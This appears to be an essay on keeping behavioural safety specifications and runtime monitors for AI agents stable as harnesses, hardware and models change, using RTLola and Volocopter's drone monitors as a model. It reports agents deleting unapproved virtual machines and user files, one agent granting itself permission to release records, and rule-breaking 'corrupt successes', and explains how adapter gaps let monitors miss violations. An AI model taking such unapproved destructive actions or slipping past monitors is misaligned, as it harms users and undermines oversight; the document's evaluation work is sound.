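# Keeping behavioural safety specifications stable while AI evaluation software, hardware and models change: lessons from stream-based runtime verification

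## What must stay fixed in a safety evaluation, and what changes around it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system stays within limits set by its developer, its users or the law. Many such tests now cover agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment service. A behavioural safety specification states what the system must or must not do, precisely enough that a program can check a record of the system's behaviour against it. The limits change slowly, while the test software, the hardware and the models change often. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch in defence staff work, where the obligations on an agent are already written and binding but the models arrive on a vendor's update schedule. Aircraft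 engineers have dealt with a similar problem through stream-based runtime verification, in which they write a monitor's specification once and connect it to each test environment through replaceable code.

Suppose an evaluator tests a coding agent against the rule that it may not delete a user's data without the user's approval. Last month, the agent broke the rule in 20 of 1,000 runs. This month, with different test software, it did so in 5 of 1,000. The fall from 2.0% to 0.5% is about three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The agent may have become more careful. Alternatively, the new software may fail to log some deletions, or it may give the agent an instruction to ask before deleting anything. What would justify comparing the two results?

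The numbers are invented, but the rule has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and its examples of severity 3 include deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user. In one internal case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes similar harm to customers, who lost files and entire operational databases.

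### The parts of an evaluation

The harness is the software that runs an evaluation. It sets the tasks, calls the model, provides a sandbox for the model to act in and scores the result. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the harness an evaluation harness and the scaffold an agent harness. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

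The serving stack, through which the model answers, lies beneath both. It consists of the hardware, the numerical precision of the calculations, the inference engine (the program that runs the model), the batching of requests and the routing of each request to a particular machine or provider. The research group Epoch AI examines each of these layers and concludes that differences in them make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

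A trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, results and other events. A monitor is a program, usually generated from a specification, that reads a trace and returns a verdict such as satisfied, violated or undecided. Harnesses log events differently, so an adapter translates each harness's log into a fixed format called the event record. For example, one harness might offer the agent a dedicated tool for deleting files and log each call to it, while another offers only a command line and logs the raw text of each command. In the event record, both kinds of deletion appear as the same event with the same fields.

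### Checking a run, proving a program and scoring an answer

Runtime verification checks an execution of a system against a specification. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a monitor that follows the execution step by step and gives a verdict based on the evidence so far. The verdict is true or false if that evidence is enough to decide whether the execution meets the specification. Otherwise it is inconclusive, because events that are still to come, or that the monitor cannot observe, could change the answer.

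For example, a monitor might check the deletion rule while an agent frees disk space for a user. The agent lists the files, asks whether it may delete the old logs, and deletes them once the user agrees. The monitor returns "undecided" after each of these events because the agent could still break the rule. If the run ends here, the verdict becomes "satisfied". If the agent goes on to delete the backups instead, which the user never mentioned, the verdict becomes "violated", and nothing the agent does later can change it.

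Model checking, one of the main methods for proving a program correct, examines every possible execution of a system and decides whether the specification holds on all of them. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network, notes that the proof often concerns a model of the system and not the code and processor that run. This limitation is severe for an agent, since a faithful model of the agent would have to cover whatever a large language model might write in reply to any user, file or web page. Runtime verification needs no such model and treats the system as a black box, but each verdict covers only one run. Any statement about how the agent behaves in general has to come from many runs and some account of how the evaluator chose them.

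Most benchmarks grade the agent's final result, but a specification can also constrain how the agent reaches it. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives the example of a code repair that passes all its tests even though the agent had earlier violated the process by trying to write to a protected file. Such cases are common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that had earned a perfect outcome score on a customer-service benchmark, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). Many of the violations were slight. The most frequent kind, in the wider set of 140 runs, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) estimates that about 27% of GPT-5's successes are "corrupt successes", in which the agent reaches the right end state but breaks the rules along the way. That figure also includes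 poor handling of the user's questions, so it overstates the share of successes that broke procedures.

The two kinds of score can also diverge in the other direction. An agent that does nothing has a violation rate of zero because it never deletes anything. OpenAI therefore reports two figures for its destructive-actions test, one for leaving the user's data alone and one for doing so while also finishing the task.

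### A specification made of streams

In stream-based runtime verification, a specification is a set of equations over streams, which are sequences of values over time. Input streams carry observations of the system, and the monitor computes output streams from them. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, explain the idea with a three-line specification in RTLola, a monitoring language they used on aircraft made by Volocopter.

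The first line, `input altitude: Float`, declares that the monitor will receive a stream of decimal numbers named "altitude". It doesn't specify their source, so they could come from a sensor in flight, a simulator or an old log file.

The second line computes the average altitude: `output average_alt @1Hz := altitude.aggregate(over: 60s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)`. Once a second (1 Hz), the monitor averages all the altitude values from the last 60 seconds. If no value has arrived in that time, the result is 0.

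The third line, `trigger average_alt > 300.0`, defines the violation. A trigger is an output stream whose values are true or false, and the monitor alerts an operator when the value is true. Because this trigger uses an average, an aircraft that has been flying steadily at 280 and jumps to 320 sets it off only after half a minute, assuming evenly spaced readings. A shorter excursion to 320 does not set it off.

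*A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations an exact meaning. At each position, the value of an output stream must equal the value of its defining expression, given the input streams. Some sets of equations have no solution under this definition, or several, as when two streams each depend on the other's current value. RTLola rejects these before the monitor runs. A stream may depend on its own past values, as a running total does, but not on its own current value. Every specification that passes the check has exactly one set of output streams for a given set of inputs, so the same inputs always lead to the same verdicts, whichever environment delivered them.

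The deletion rule can be written the same way. One input stream carries the target of each deletion, and another carries the targets the user approves for deletion. An output stream keeps the set of targets approved so far, and the trigger is true when a deletion's target is not in that set. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean-up of the wrong virtual machines would set off the trigger, because the user had approved deleting other machines.

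### The measured rate

A safety evaluation repeats this check over many runs and reports how often the verdict is a violation. In symbols:

r = P(φ(obs(τ)) = violation), where the trace τ comes from the distribution D.

In the formula, τ (tau) is the trace of one run, and obs(τ) is the event record that the monitor receives from the adapter. φ (phi) is the specification, treated as a function that turns an event record into a verdict. D is the probability distribution over traces for a given model, scaffold, serving stack and set of tasks. It is a distribution because the same agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task. The measured violation rate r is the probability that a run from D ends in a violation, and the evaluator's 20 out of 1,000 is an estimate of it.

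A change in φ, obs or D alone can change r. The engineers on the Volocopter project kept the specification separate from its integration. This protects φ, because a new harness can be connected by writing a new adapter, without changing the rule. That protection is useful in AI evaluation, where φ often drifts. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its severity levels are similar but not directly comparable to those in earlier cards, and that policies, graders and datasets change over time. A grader that is itself a language model is part of φ, so replacing it with a newer model changes φ even if its written instructions stay the same.

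The separation protects obs only if each adapter is correct. An adapter that sends feet when the specification expects metres will report an aircraft at 100 metres as flying at 328, and the altitude trigger will fire wrongly. Losing the altitude readings is worse, because the average falls back to 0 and the monitor raises no alarm however high the aircraft climbs. Similarly, the deletion rule will miss deletions if its adapter recognises the deletion tool but not the command-line equivalent. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a model's claim that an action was approved is not evidence that it was, so an adapter that converts the agent's "the user agreed to this" into an approval event will hide violations. Ferrando's guarantees for monitored agents assume that the adapters are correct.

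Even an error-free adapter can pass on too little information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the contents of the trace matter as much to the method's usefulness as the expressive power of the specification language. Similarly, in OpenAI's experience, language-model monitors did substantially better with access to the agent's reasoning than with access to its actions alone. Missing information may also turn a verdict of "violated" into "undecided", which lowers r even though the agent has behaved no better. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of undecided runs next to the violation rate.

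The separation does not keep D fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of simulated workplace runs, and in 0.0% once its instructions included a policy on when to ask for confirmation. A developer also changes D when it responds to an incident. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI steered users towards safer permission modes and added safeguards after GPT-5.6 wiped some users' home directories. A violation rate measured before those changes may poorly predict the rate after them, even though the rule against unapproved deletion has not changed.

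Whether the specification still means what it meant depends on φ and obs, while whether an old result still describes the system depends on D as well. If the evaluator in the opening example used the same φ both times and both adapters are right, then 2.0% and 0.5% are measurements of the same quantity, and the agent as tested this month does break the rule less often. The evaluator can credit the model with the improvement only if the scaffold, serving stack and tasks stayed the same, or if the evaluator knows how much their changes contributed. Last month's 2.0% is no longer an estimate for the current set-up unless there is some reason to think that the changes did not affect the rate.

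One response is to freeze everything except the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* when the aim is to compare models. They cite graphics processor testers, who run every chip on the same platform and driver and don't compare scores across driver generations. Without such control, they write, a score depends on both the model and when it was tested. The argument is sound for ranking models, but it is less useful to someone who has to vouch for a deployed agent, because the scaffolds of deployed products change, which Zhu and colleagues explicitly allow.

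Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used simulated conversations to estimate how often the model would misbehave in use. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, it had real usage data to compare with those estimates, but it had changed the simulation pipeline so much that it judged a fair comparison infeasible.

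## How Volocopter's monitors stayed unchanged from log files to test flights

Aircraft developers also move from simulation to real use, but they know in advance that the test environment will change at every stage. Volocopter, a German company that designed electric air taxis and cargo drones, spent three years developing monitors that could be used at every stage. It worked with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and CISPA, the research centre in Saarbrücken that develops RTLola. The main finding, according to Baumeister and colleagues, was that the specification stayed stable throughout development, while each stage needed its own way of connecting the monitor. They conclude that engineers should keep the specification separate from the code that connects the monitor to each environment.

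### Earlier monitors on research aircraft

According to Finkbeiner's *RTLola* (2021), the collaboration with DLR began in 2015 and the one with Volocopter in 2020. The early work used Lola, the language RTLola grew from. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2017) describes a year-long trial on DLR's ARTIS fleet of unmanned research aircraft. The aircraft's software had many modules under constant development, and a change to one module's interface could cause problems in others that relied on it. The team wrote specifications with the engineers responsible for each component, debugged them on stored log files, and then ran them on a real flight computer during simulated missions.

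The monitor needed live data, but ARTIS had no shared data bus to read from. The team attached the monitor to the interface that already wrote the log files, then checked whether the extra work disturbed the aircraft's own software. The navigation, control and mission modules kept delivering data 50 times a second. The rate changed slightly, to 50.3 at most, when the monitors processed their readings in bursts of 100.

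Lola moves all streams forward on one common clock. RTLola also accepts readings that arrive at different rates, and it can compute values on a timer. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues compiled RTLola specifications into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The monitor had its own chip, so it could not take processor time or memory from the flight controls. One specification checked the GPS readings, another compared them with the accelerometer, and a third checked whether the aircraft crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. Each needed at most about 600 bytes of memory and 2.1 watts of power.

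The team tested the chip by replaying sensor data from past missions, at the original rate, through a control computer identical to the one on the aircraft. The monitor could only observe the aircraft, not influence it, so a replay gave it the same data as a real flight would have. It detected all twelve crossings of the geofence. It also raised 113 GPS alarms on data recorded while people pushed an aircraft by hand around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals had caused speed errors of up to 1.5 metres per second. The planned flight test had not yet taken place when the paper appeared. Schirmer (2026), the engineer who fitted the hardware, confirms in the doctoral thesis *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that the chip later flew on superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter.

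### Four environments and one frozen specification

These trials connected a monitor to one particular set-up at a time. Volocopter wanted to use the same monitors throughout an aircraft's development. The company aimed for the safety level of an airliner, one failure per billion flight hours, and followed the ARP4754b standard. Under this standard, engineers validate each new component in increasingly realistic environments. A monitor is a safety-critical component, so it has to go through the same steps.

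| Environment | Where the data come from | What the step can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-file analysis | Recorded traces, usually in CSV files (plain-text tables) | Whether the specification gives the right verdicts |
| Software-in-the-loop | A Matlab simulation or a simplified replay of log files | How the monitor behaves over time |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | A replay of simulated data or real flights on the aircraft's own hardware | The effects of limited computing resources, and further timing effects |
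| Flight test | The VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg and has a range of 40 km | The effects of the real aircraft, ground system and surroundings |

The engineers settle the specification during log-file analysis. They run the monitor on traces that satisfy the specification and traces that violate it, compare the verdicts with the correct answers, and refine the requirements where necessary. After that, the specification has to stay the same. If an engineer raised a time limit from 200 to 250 milliseconds to silence false alarms on the real hardware, the earlier results would apply only to the old specification, and nobody would have checked the new one against known cases.

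The specifications that Baumeister and colleagues describe therefore stayed stable partly because the process required it. They do not say how often engineers wanted to change a frozen specification, or how often they did. The need must arise sometimes, because most behaviour over time becomes visible only in the software simulation, after the freeze. If the simulation reveals a timing error in the specification itself, the engineers have to correct it and return to the log files.

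Testing a specification on log files can also miss errors in it. Schirmer developed SpecVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that a specification provides certain guarantees under certain assumptions. It found previously unknown critical bugs in existing avionics specifications. Freezing a specification preserves any such bugs.

### A fixed core between two converters

RTLola generates the monitor's core from the specification. The core accepts data in one internal format, the monitor input, and produces results in another, the monitor output. Neither format depends on the environment. Two components act as an adapter between the core and its environment. The event conversion component turns the aircraft's data into monitor input, and the verdict conversion component turns monitor output into a form the receiving system can use.

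Event conversion has two parts. The Event Source acquires the data, for example by reading a file or listening to a network connection. Its single function, `next_event`, signals that the monitor is ready and fetches the next event. The Event Factory then translates the event into monitor input.

For example, a specification might declare two input streams, `GPS_lat` and `GPS_lon`, for the aircraft's latitude and longitude. During log-file analysis, an Event Source reads the next line of a CSV file, which contains the values 49.23 and 7.00. A ready-made Event Factory for CSV files looks up which column belongs to which stream and passes both values to the core.

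In a test flight, the same two values arrive over a TCP connection as bytes in Volocopter's own message format. A different Event Source receives the bytes, and a different Event Factory splits them into fields. An engineer can produce this factory by describing the message as a data structure named `GPS` with the fields `lat` and `lon`. RTLola then generates the translation code and links the fields to `GPS_lat` and `GPS_lon`. The core receives 49.23 and 7.00, as it did from the file.

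The split into two parts saves work because a source does not depend on the format of the data it fetches. RTLola has ready-made sources for files, standard input and three network protocols, and factories for CSV, recorded network traffic and binary data. These eight components can form up to fifteen combinations. Baumeister and colleagues found the existing sources sufficient in all four environments. They had to create new factories, but this took no knowledge of the monitor's internals, which matters in a company where people who are not monitoring experts maintain the code.

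Before the first event arrives, the Event Factory tries to match each input stream in the specification to a piece of the incoming data. Extra data cause no problems, but if a stream has no match, the factory returns an error and the monitor does not start. This prevents an engineer from connecting a monitor to a new environment and trusting a lack of alerts when an input is missing.

The start-up check cannot verify that the data are correct, so a monitor will start normally even if its adapter swaps latitude and longitude. The check also cannot detect a sensor that fails mid-flight. The specification has to cover that case, as the superARTIS specification did with a trigger that fired if fewer than ten GPS readings had arrived in the last three seconds.

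Verdict conversion works in the opposite direction, translating a result and then sending it. The results can become annotations in a log file after a flight or messages to the ground station during one. In the RTLola tutorial, Baumeister and colleagues give an in-flight example in which a drone's monitor sends its trigger messages over TCP to a pilot, who can then take over.

### A 200-millisecond watchdog

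One of Volocopter's specifications tested a remote-control system, which receives flight commands from several sources and selects the one the aircraft should follow. The system included products from outside suppliers, so the engineers checked it through its inputs and outputs. The results could also serve as evidence for the aviation authorities.

The system contains several computers for redundancy. If one of them loses its connection to the main controller, it must switch to the secondary controller within 200 milliseconds. A monitor that only reacts to incoming events could miss a switch that never happens, so the monitor needs its own clock to detect when the deadline has passed.

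RTLola can time a controller switch with streams that begin and end while the monitor is running. When the connection fails, the monitor creates a stream with the instruction `eval @200ms with false`, which makes the stream produce "false" after 200 milliseconds. If the computer switches controllers after 150 milliseconds, for example, the monitor closes the stream before it produces anything, and the verdict remains positive. If 200 milliseconds pass without a switch, the stream produces "false" and the monitor reports a violation. The monitor also closes the stream if both controllers are disconnected, because there is then no controller to switch to.

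An adapter can change the watchdog's verdict without altering any readings. RTLola's command-line interpreter takes the time of each event from a column when it analyses a CSV file, but uses the event's arrival time when it receives live data. Suppose the computer switches 180 milliseconds after the connection is lost, but the message about the switch takes 40 milliseconds longer to reach the monitor than the message about the lost connection did. A log with accurate times yields "satisfied", while the live monitor measures 220 milliseconds and reports a violation. Tests on log files alone would not reveal this difference.

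A simpler rule in the same specification requires each log message's sequence number to be one higher than the last. This rule is similarly ambiguous, because a gap in the numbers breaks it whether the computer skipped a message or the connection to the monitor lost it.

### Flight phases and other specifications

Another specification identifies the aircraft's phase of flight. It converts readings from several sensors into yes-or-no flags, such as whether the average rotor speed is above a threshold, and uses them to determine the phase. In the first phase, the rotors are turning too slowly for flight, and the aircraft is neither taking off nor in the landed state.

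The sensors report at different rates, so at any moment some flags are newer than others. The specification therefore calculates how often each flag was true over the last second. If the rotor flag was true in eight of ten updates, for example, its value is 80%, which the specification compares with another threshold. This makes the outcome depend less on the exact order in which an environment delivers its readings.

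Engineers used this specification on log files to divide past flights into phases and find moments with no clear phase. In the two kinds of simulation, they used it to examine the monitor's timing and its handling of readings that arrive at different times. For the test flight, they connected the monitor to the ground station, where it checked that the aircraft was always in a recognisable phase.

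The project produced three further specifications:

- System checks covered battery level, voltage drops, limits on acceleration and disagreements between sensors before take-off.
- A geofence specification, which the team took over from earlier RTLola studies and extended, estimated how long the aircraft had until it would cross the boundary.
- A specification for collision avoidance compared the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast with those from a second sensor, because an attacker can fake the broadcasts.

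The team tested each monitor in at least two of the four environments, but not every monitor was used in a test flight. A monitor could meet that minimum with log files and a software simulation, neither of which involves the real aircraft. Outsiders can repeat only part of the work, because the system checks are unpublished and some streams in the published specifications have arbitrary constants in place of sensitive information. The system checks were withheld because they reveal too much about the aircraft.

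Baumeister and colleagues also say the separation let them react quickly to the frequent changes in the aircraft's hardware and software at a start-up. They give no figures for the time saved and had no comparable project without the separation. Several of them had developed RTLola themselves. Their paper is good evidence that the method can work in an industrial project, but not of how much time it saves.

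### How other tools connect their monitors

The same problem arises with other monitoring tools for aircraft and robots, which differ in how much of the work of connecting a monitor to the system they leave to the user. Copilot, which NASA has funded since 2008, generates monitors in C from a stream specification. Developers then have to link the code into a larger application and supply it with data. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues built Ogma to connect Copilot with FRET, a tool in which engineers write requirements in structured English.

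Ogma can also generate the software around the monitor. It produces either a standalone Copilot monitor or a complete package for NASA's Core Flight System or the Robot Operating System (ROS 2) (NASA, 2023). Developers can add a package to an existing system without linking it by hand. A company with its own message format, like Volocopter, would still have to connect the standalone monitor itself, because Ogma generates packages only for the platforms it supports. Ogma's monitors only detect violations, and users must decide how to respond to them, according to Space ROS, a project that adapts ROS for use in space.

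R2U2, another monitoring tool for unmanned aircraft, takes a more general approach. Baumeister and colleagues explain that its version 3.0 lets a specification declare C-like data structures, so engineers can forward the structures they already use. The monitoring language TeSSLa instead has keywords for subscribing to ROS topics, the named channels over which the parts of a robot exchange messages. These keywords are convenient on a robot that runs ROS, but they tie the specification to that platform.

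Schirmer's thesis describes an adapter that connects RTLola to ROS 2 without adding such keywords to the specification. The adapter gets the list of topics from the running system, generates code that subscribes to them, and matches their fields to input streams by name. It reports an error if an input stream has no match. It ignores fields that contain variable-length lists, so specifications cannot use them.

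Schirmer's team tested the adapter on a six-rotor drone with a machine-learning component that looked for people near a landing site. The monitor accepted a detection only if a laser scanner had also found an object there. The autopilot offered more than 50 topics, and the adapter generated the code for all those the monitor needed. The team generated this code during ground tests and then froze it so that the flight used the same adapter as the tests, whereas Volocopter's rule covered only the specification.

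### Aircraft details inside the specification

A change to the aircraft or its mission can still force a change to the specification if the specification contains details of either. In the drone experiment, the laser scanner and the camera recorded the scene from different angles, and the specification converted positions from one image to the other. The conversion formula contained fixed numbers that suited this pair of instruments and only a certain range of altitudes. A camera with a different lens would need new numbers in the specification, even though the rule about confirming detections would be the same.

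Geofences have the same problem. The superARTIS specification contained the corners of the permitted area as constants, so a mission elsewhere required a new specification. Schirmer observes that changes to the permitted area or the aircraft's limits often require updates to the specification, and built a tool that generates the new version automatically. Volocopter's finding of stability therefore applies to moving a specification between test environments, but not to every new mission or aircraft.

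Very small hardware can also force changes to a specification. In *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources*, Baumeister, Bhaduri and colleagues put RTLola monitors on the Crazyflie, a 29-gram drone that cannot carry a separate computer for them. Some specifications created a new stream for each item to be checked, such as a waypoint, so their memory use had no fixed limit. The team could write out every stream in advance, which lengthened the geofence specification from 92 lines to 483. Or it could set a maximum number of streams in the specification and have the monitor discard some when it reached the limit, which may change the monitor's verdicts.

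AI evaluators face a further difficulty because the meaning of an agent's actions varies more between environments than the meaning of a sensor reading. An altitude in metres refers to the same quantity in a log file, a simulator and a flying aircraft. Its accuracy may vary, since a simulator that leaves out reflected signals will not reproduce the GPS errors from the enclosed yard, but the adapter does little more than find the number and convert its unit. When an agent calls a tool named `remove_file`, one harness may erase the file while another moves it to a recycling folder, and whoever writes the adapter has to decide whether both are deletions. The harness can also change how the agent behaves, whereas the format of a drone's log does not affect how it flies.

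## Writing a behavioural specification that names no harness

The specification must define deletion by its effect so that whoever writes an adapter can decide whether `remove_file` deletes a file. The rule that an agent may not delete a user's data without approval leaves deletion undefined. A more precise rule is that before an agent takes a destructive action on an object, someone other than the agent must have approved destroying that object. An object is anything the user could lose, such as a file, a virtual machine or a calendar entry. An action is destructive if the user cannot restore the object by ordinary means. A tool that erases a file is therefore destructive and one that moves it to a recycling folder is not, whatever the tools are called.

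The words "someone other than the agent" close a loophole that Kekatos and colleagues found in their own rules. Their agent handled casualty records and had access to the tools that grant permission to release one. It granted itself permission and released a record, which satisfied the rule requiring prior permission. The researchers then changed the rule to require permission from another party.

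The evaluator also has to decide what counts as approval, such as whether the agent must ask again when the user opens with "delete old.log". In the version here, that request counts as approval because the user has named the object.

### Kinds of action instead of tool names

A formal rule can instead refer to particular tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which stops an agent from making tool calls that break a policy. One policy, from a customer-service benchmark, requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The paper's example formula requires a successful call to `find_user_id_by_email` before any call to `get_order_details`.

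If another harness called the second tool `lookup_order`, this formula would never apply, and an agent that never identified the customer would appear to comply. Even in the original harness, the formula doesn't cover the whole policy, because the policy allows a second way to identify the customer and applies to every task. Naming tools is reasonable for Agent-C, which guards one application with a fixed set of tools and raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%. It is a poor choice for a rule that has to keep working when the harness changes.

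*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses kinds of action. Its five general rules each require earlier approval for one kind:

- destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it
- removing a protection, such as a lock
- committing money
- sending data outside
- operating a device or changing its settings

The adapter assigns each tool call to one of these kinds. Kekatos and colleagues moved their framework from medical evacuation to military supply with about forty lines of new content, including a table that mapped the new tools onto existing operations. They had designed the supply scenarios to closely match the medical ones, so mapping a less similar domain would probably take more work.

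Some rules also depend on facts that do not appear in any tool call. Agent-C, for instance, queries the application's data to check that an order belongs to the customer. A specification that names no harness can declare ownership as an input that each adapter supplies.

### The approval rule in first-order temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models. Its basic form, linear temporal logic, works with fixed yes-or-no statements. The approval rule would need a separate statement for every object, including files that do not exist when the evaluator writes the rule. First-order temporal logic solves this with variables:

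ALWAYS FORALL o. (destructive(o) IMPLIES ONCE approved(o))

ONCE means "now or at some earlier point". The formula therefore means that at every point in the run, for every object o, a destructive action on o requires an approval of o by that point. MonPoly, which Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe as a tool for finding every policy violation in a log, can search for the opposite:

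destructive(o) AND NOT ONCE approved(o)

Suppose the user approves `old.log`, and the agent deletes it and then deletes `backup.tar`. At the first deletion, o stands for `old.log`, which the user approved, so there is no match. At the second, o stands for `backup.tar`, which nobody approved, so MonPoly reports `backup.tar` and the time of its deletion.

The variable has to stand for the right thing. The general rules that the replay study tested on STAC, a collection of recorded attacks, used it to stand for the whole chain of calls, so an approval for `old.log` would have permitted the deletion of `backup.tar` in the same chain.

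ONCE also makes an approval permanent. If the user may withdraw it, the evaluator can replace ONCE approved(o) with (NOT revoked(o)) SINCE approved(o). The new formula is true only if someone approved the object and nobody has revoked the approval since.

### The same rule as streams

In RTLola, the stream language from the Volocopter project, the rule looks like this:

```
input approved_object: String
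input destroyed_object: String

output approval(o)
  spawn with approved_object
  eval @approved_object when approved_object = o with true

trigger !approval(destroyed_object).hold(or: false)
  "Destructive action without approval"
```

The parameter `o` serves the same purpose as the logical variable. When an approval for a new object arrives, `spawn` creates a copy of the `approval` stream for that object, and `eval` sets its value to "true". When a destructive action arrives, the trigger looks up the copy for the destroyed object. `old.log` has a copy, so the trigger does not fire. Because there is no copy for `backup.tar`, `hold(or: false)` returns "false" and the trigger fires.

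Baumeister and colleagues use the same pattern in their tutorial to track each aircraft near a drone separately. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) sets out RTLola's grammar, which also has a `close` clause that an evaluator could use to withdraw an approval.

Streams are particularly convenient for numbers. One more trigger limits the agent to 20 destructive actions an hour:

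```
trigger @60s destroyed_object.aggregate(over: 3600s, using: count) > 20
  "Too many destructive actions"
```

Once a minute, the monitor counts the destructive actions of the past hour. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring*, made such windows efficient by dividing them into intervals and reusing a summary of each. Here the monitor can keep 60 one-minute counts instead of every event, so its memory use does not grow with the number of deletions. This method loses a little precision. If 21 deletions are spread over 59 and a half minutes, the first may have left the window before the next count.

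Whether an agent breaks an hourly limit depends partly on how fast the test set-up runs. On faster hardware, an agent may carry out the same 30 approved deletions in half an hour instead of two hours, and so break the limit without behaving any differently. A limit per run avoids this problem. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) shows how to keep the count, using a stream that adds one to its previous value whenever a certain event occurs. This count needs no clock, so it also works on logs that record only the order of events.

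### Four classes of property and their formalisms

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts policies into four classes by what a monitor needs to decide them. The table applies these classes to destructive actions.

| What decides the verdict | Example | Suitable formalism |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | The agent never deletes an object marked as protected | A simple condition in any language |
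| Data from earlier events | The agent deletes an object only after someone approved that object | First-order temporal logic |
| Elapsed time | The approval is less than 24 hours old; the agent deletes at most 20 objects an hour | First-order temporal logic with time limits, or a stream language for counts and averages |
| The meaning of text | The user's reply amounts to an approval | A classifier or model judge |

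The boundaries between formalisms are not strict. The approval rule uses data from earlier events, and RTLola can express it. Stream languages become awkward when a rule has to match several unknown names at once. Suppose any member of the team that owns an object may approve its deletion. The monitor must then link the object to a team, the team to a person and the person to an approval. First-order logic expresses this directly:

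ONCE EXISTS t, u. (owns(t, o) AND member(u, t) AND approved(u, o))

In a stream language, the engineer has to organise these links by hand.

Conversely, MonPoly can check rules that count events. One such rule in the replay study allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. On a log with operations at hours 0, 2 and 5, MonPoly reports a violation at hour 5. Each operation in that log has its own number, because otherwise the logic would treat three identical operations of device 7 as one fact. A stream language doesn't need these numbers because it counts events as they arrive.

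Time limits attach to the logical operators. If times are in hours, ONCE[0,24] means that an approval counts only if it is at most 24 hours old. The researchers tested a similar rule for exporting data. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent, rejected one made after 48 hours, and accepted one made ten hours after the user had renewed consent. The researchers had to write the logs for this test themselves because the public ones had no timestamps.

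Some first-order monitors lack these features. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the basic version of the monitor DejaVu has no time windows, and that DejaVu can compare two values for equality but not for size. The basic version could run the plain approval rule, but not the 24-hour one.

### A judge's label as an input stream

Suppose the user replies "fine, clear out the old stuff". Whether this approves deleting `old.log` depends on the conversation, so a formula over tool calls cannot settle it. The evaluator can instead use a judge (a classifier or language model that labels text) and feed its output into the specification as another input stream, such as `input judged_approval: String`, which carries the name of each object the judge labels as approved. The logic that connects approvals to deletions does not change.

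An alternative is to give a language model the whole log and ask whether the agent broke the rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared this approach with its own method, in which a language model labels the events at each step and a temporal-logic monitor checks the order of the labels. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked and did science experiments in text-based simulations. Even small models used as labellers outperformed the largest models judging alone. Giving the lone judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about order rather than recognising events.

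To isolate that difficulty, the researchers also asked models whether one event followed another in an artificial log, varying the gap between the events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate once the gap reached about ten steps, and their accuracy eventually fell almost to the level of guessing. The strongest models handled this simple pattern well but declined similarly on a more complex one. The models had no tools, and the first comparison used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old. A newer judge might do better, especially if it can write and run its own monitoring code.

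Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's definite verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, but labelling accuracy was 98–99% in the science setting and only 77–79% for the deliveries. Even a low error rate per label can leave most runs with at least one error. If a run needs 50 labels, each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Not every error changes the verdict, but an evaluator should measure the error rate on whole runs as well as on single labels.

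With that information, the evaluator can correct the violation rate. Let r be the true rate, s the share of violating runs that the monitor flags, and c the share of compliant runs that it passes. The expected measured rate m is then:

m = s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r), so r = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If the monitor flags 5% of runs, with sensitivity s = 0.90 and specificity c = 0.97, the corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. More than half of the flags would be false. Both s and c must be measured on runs similar to those in the evaluation, and they apply to one version of the judge, so the specification should record the judge's version and error rates.

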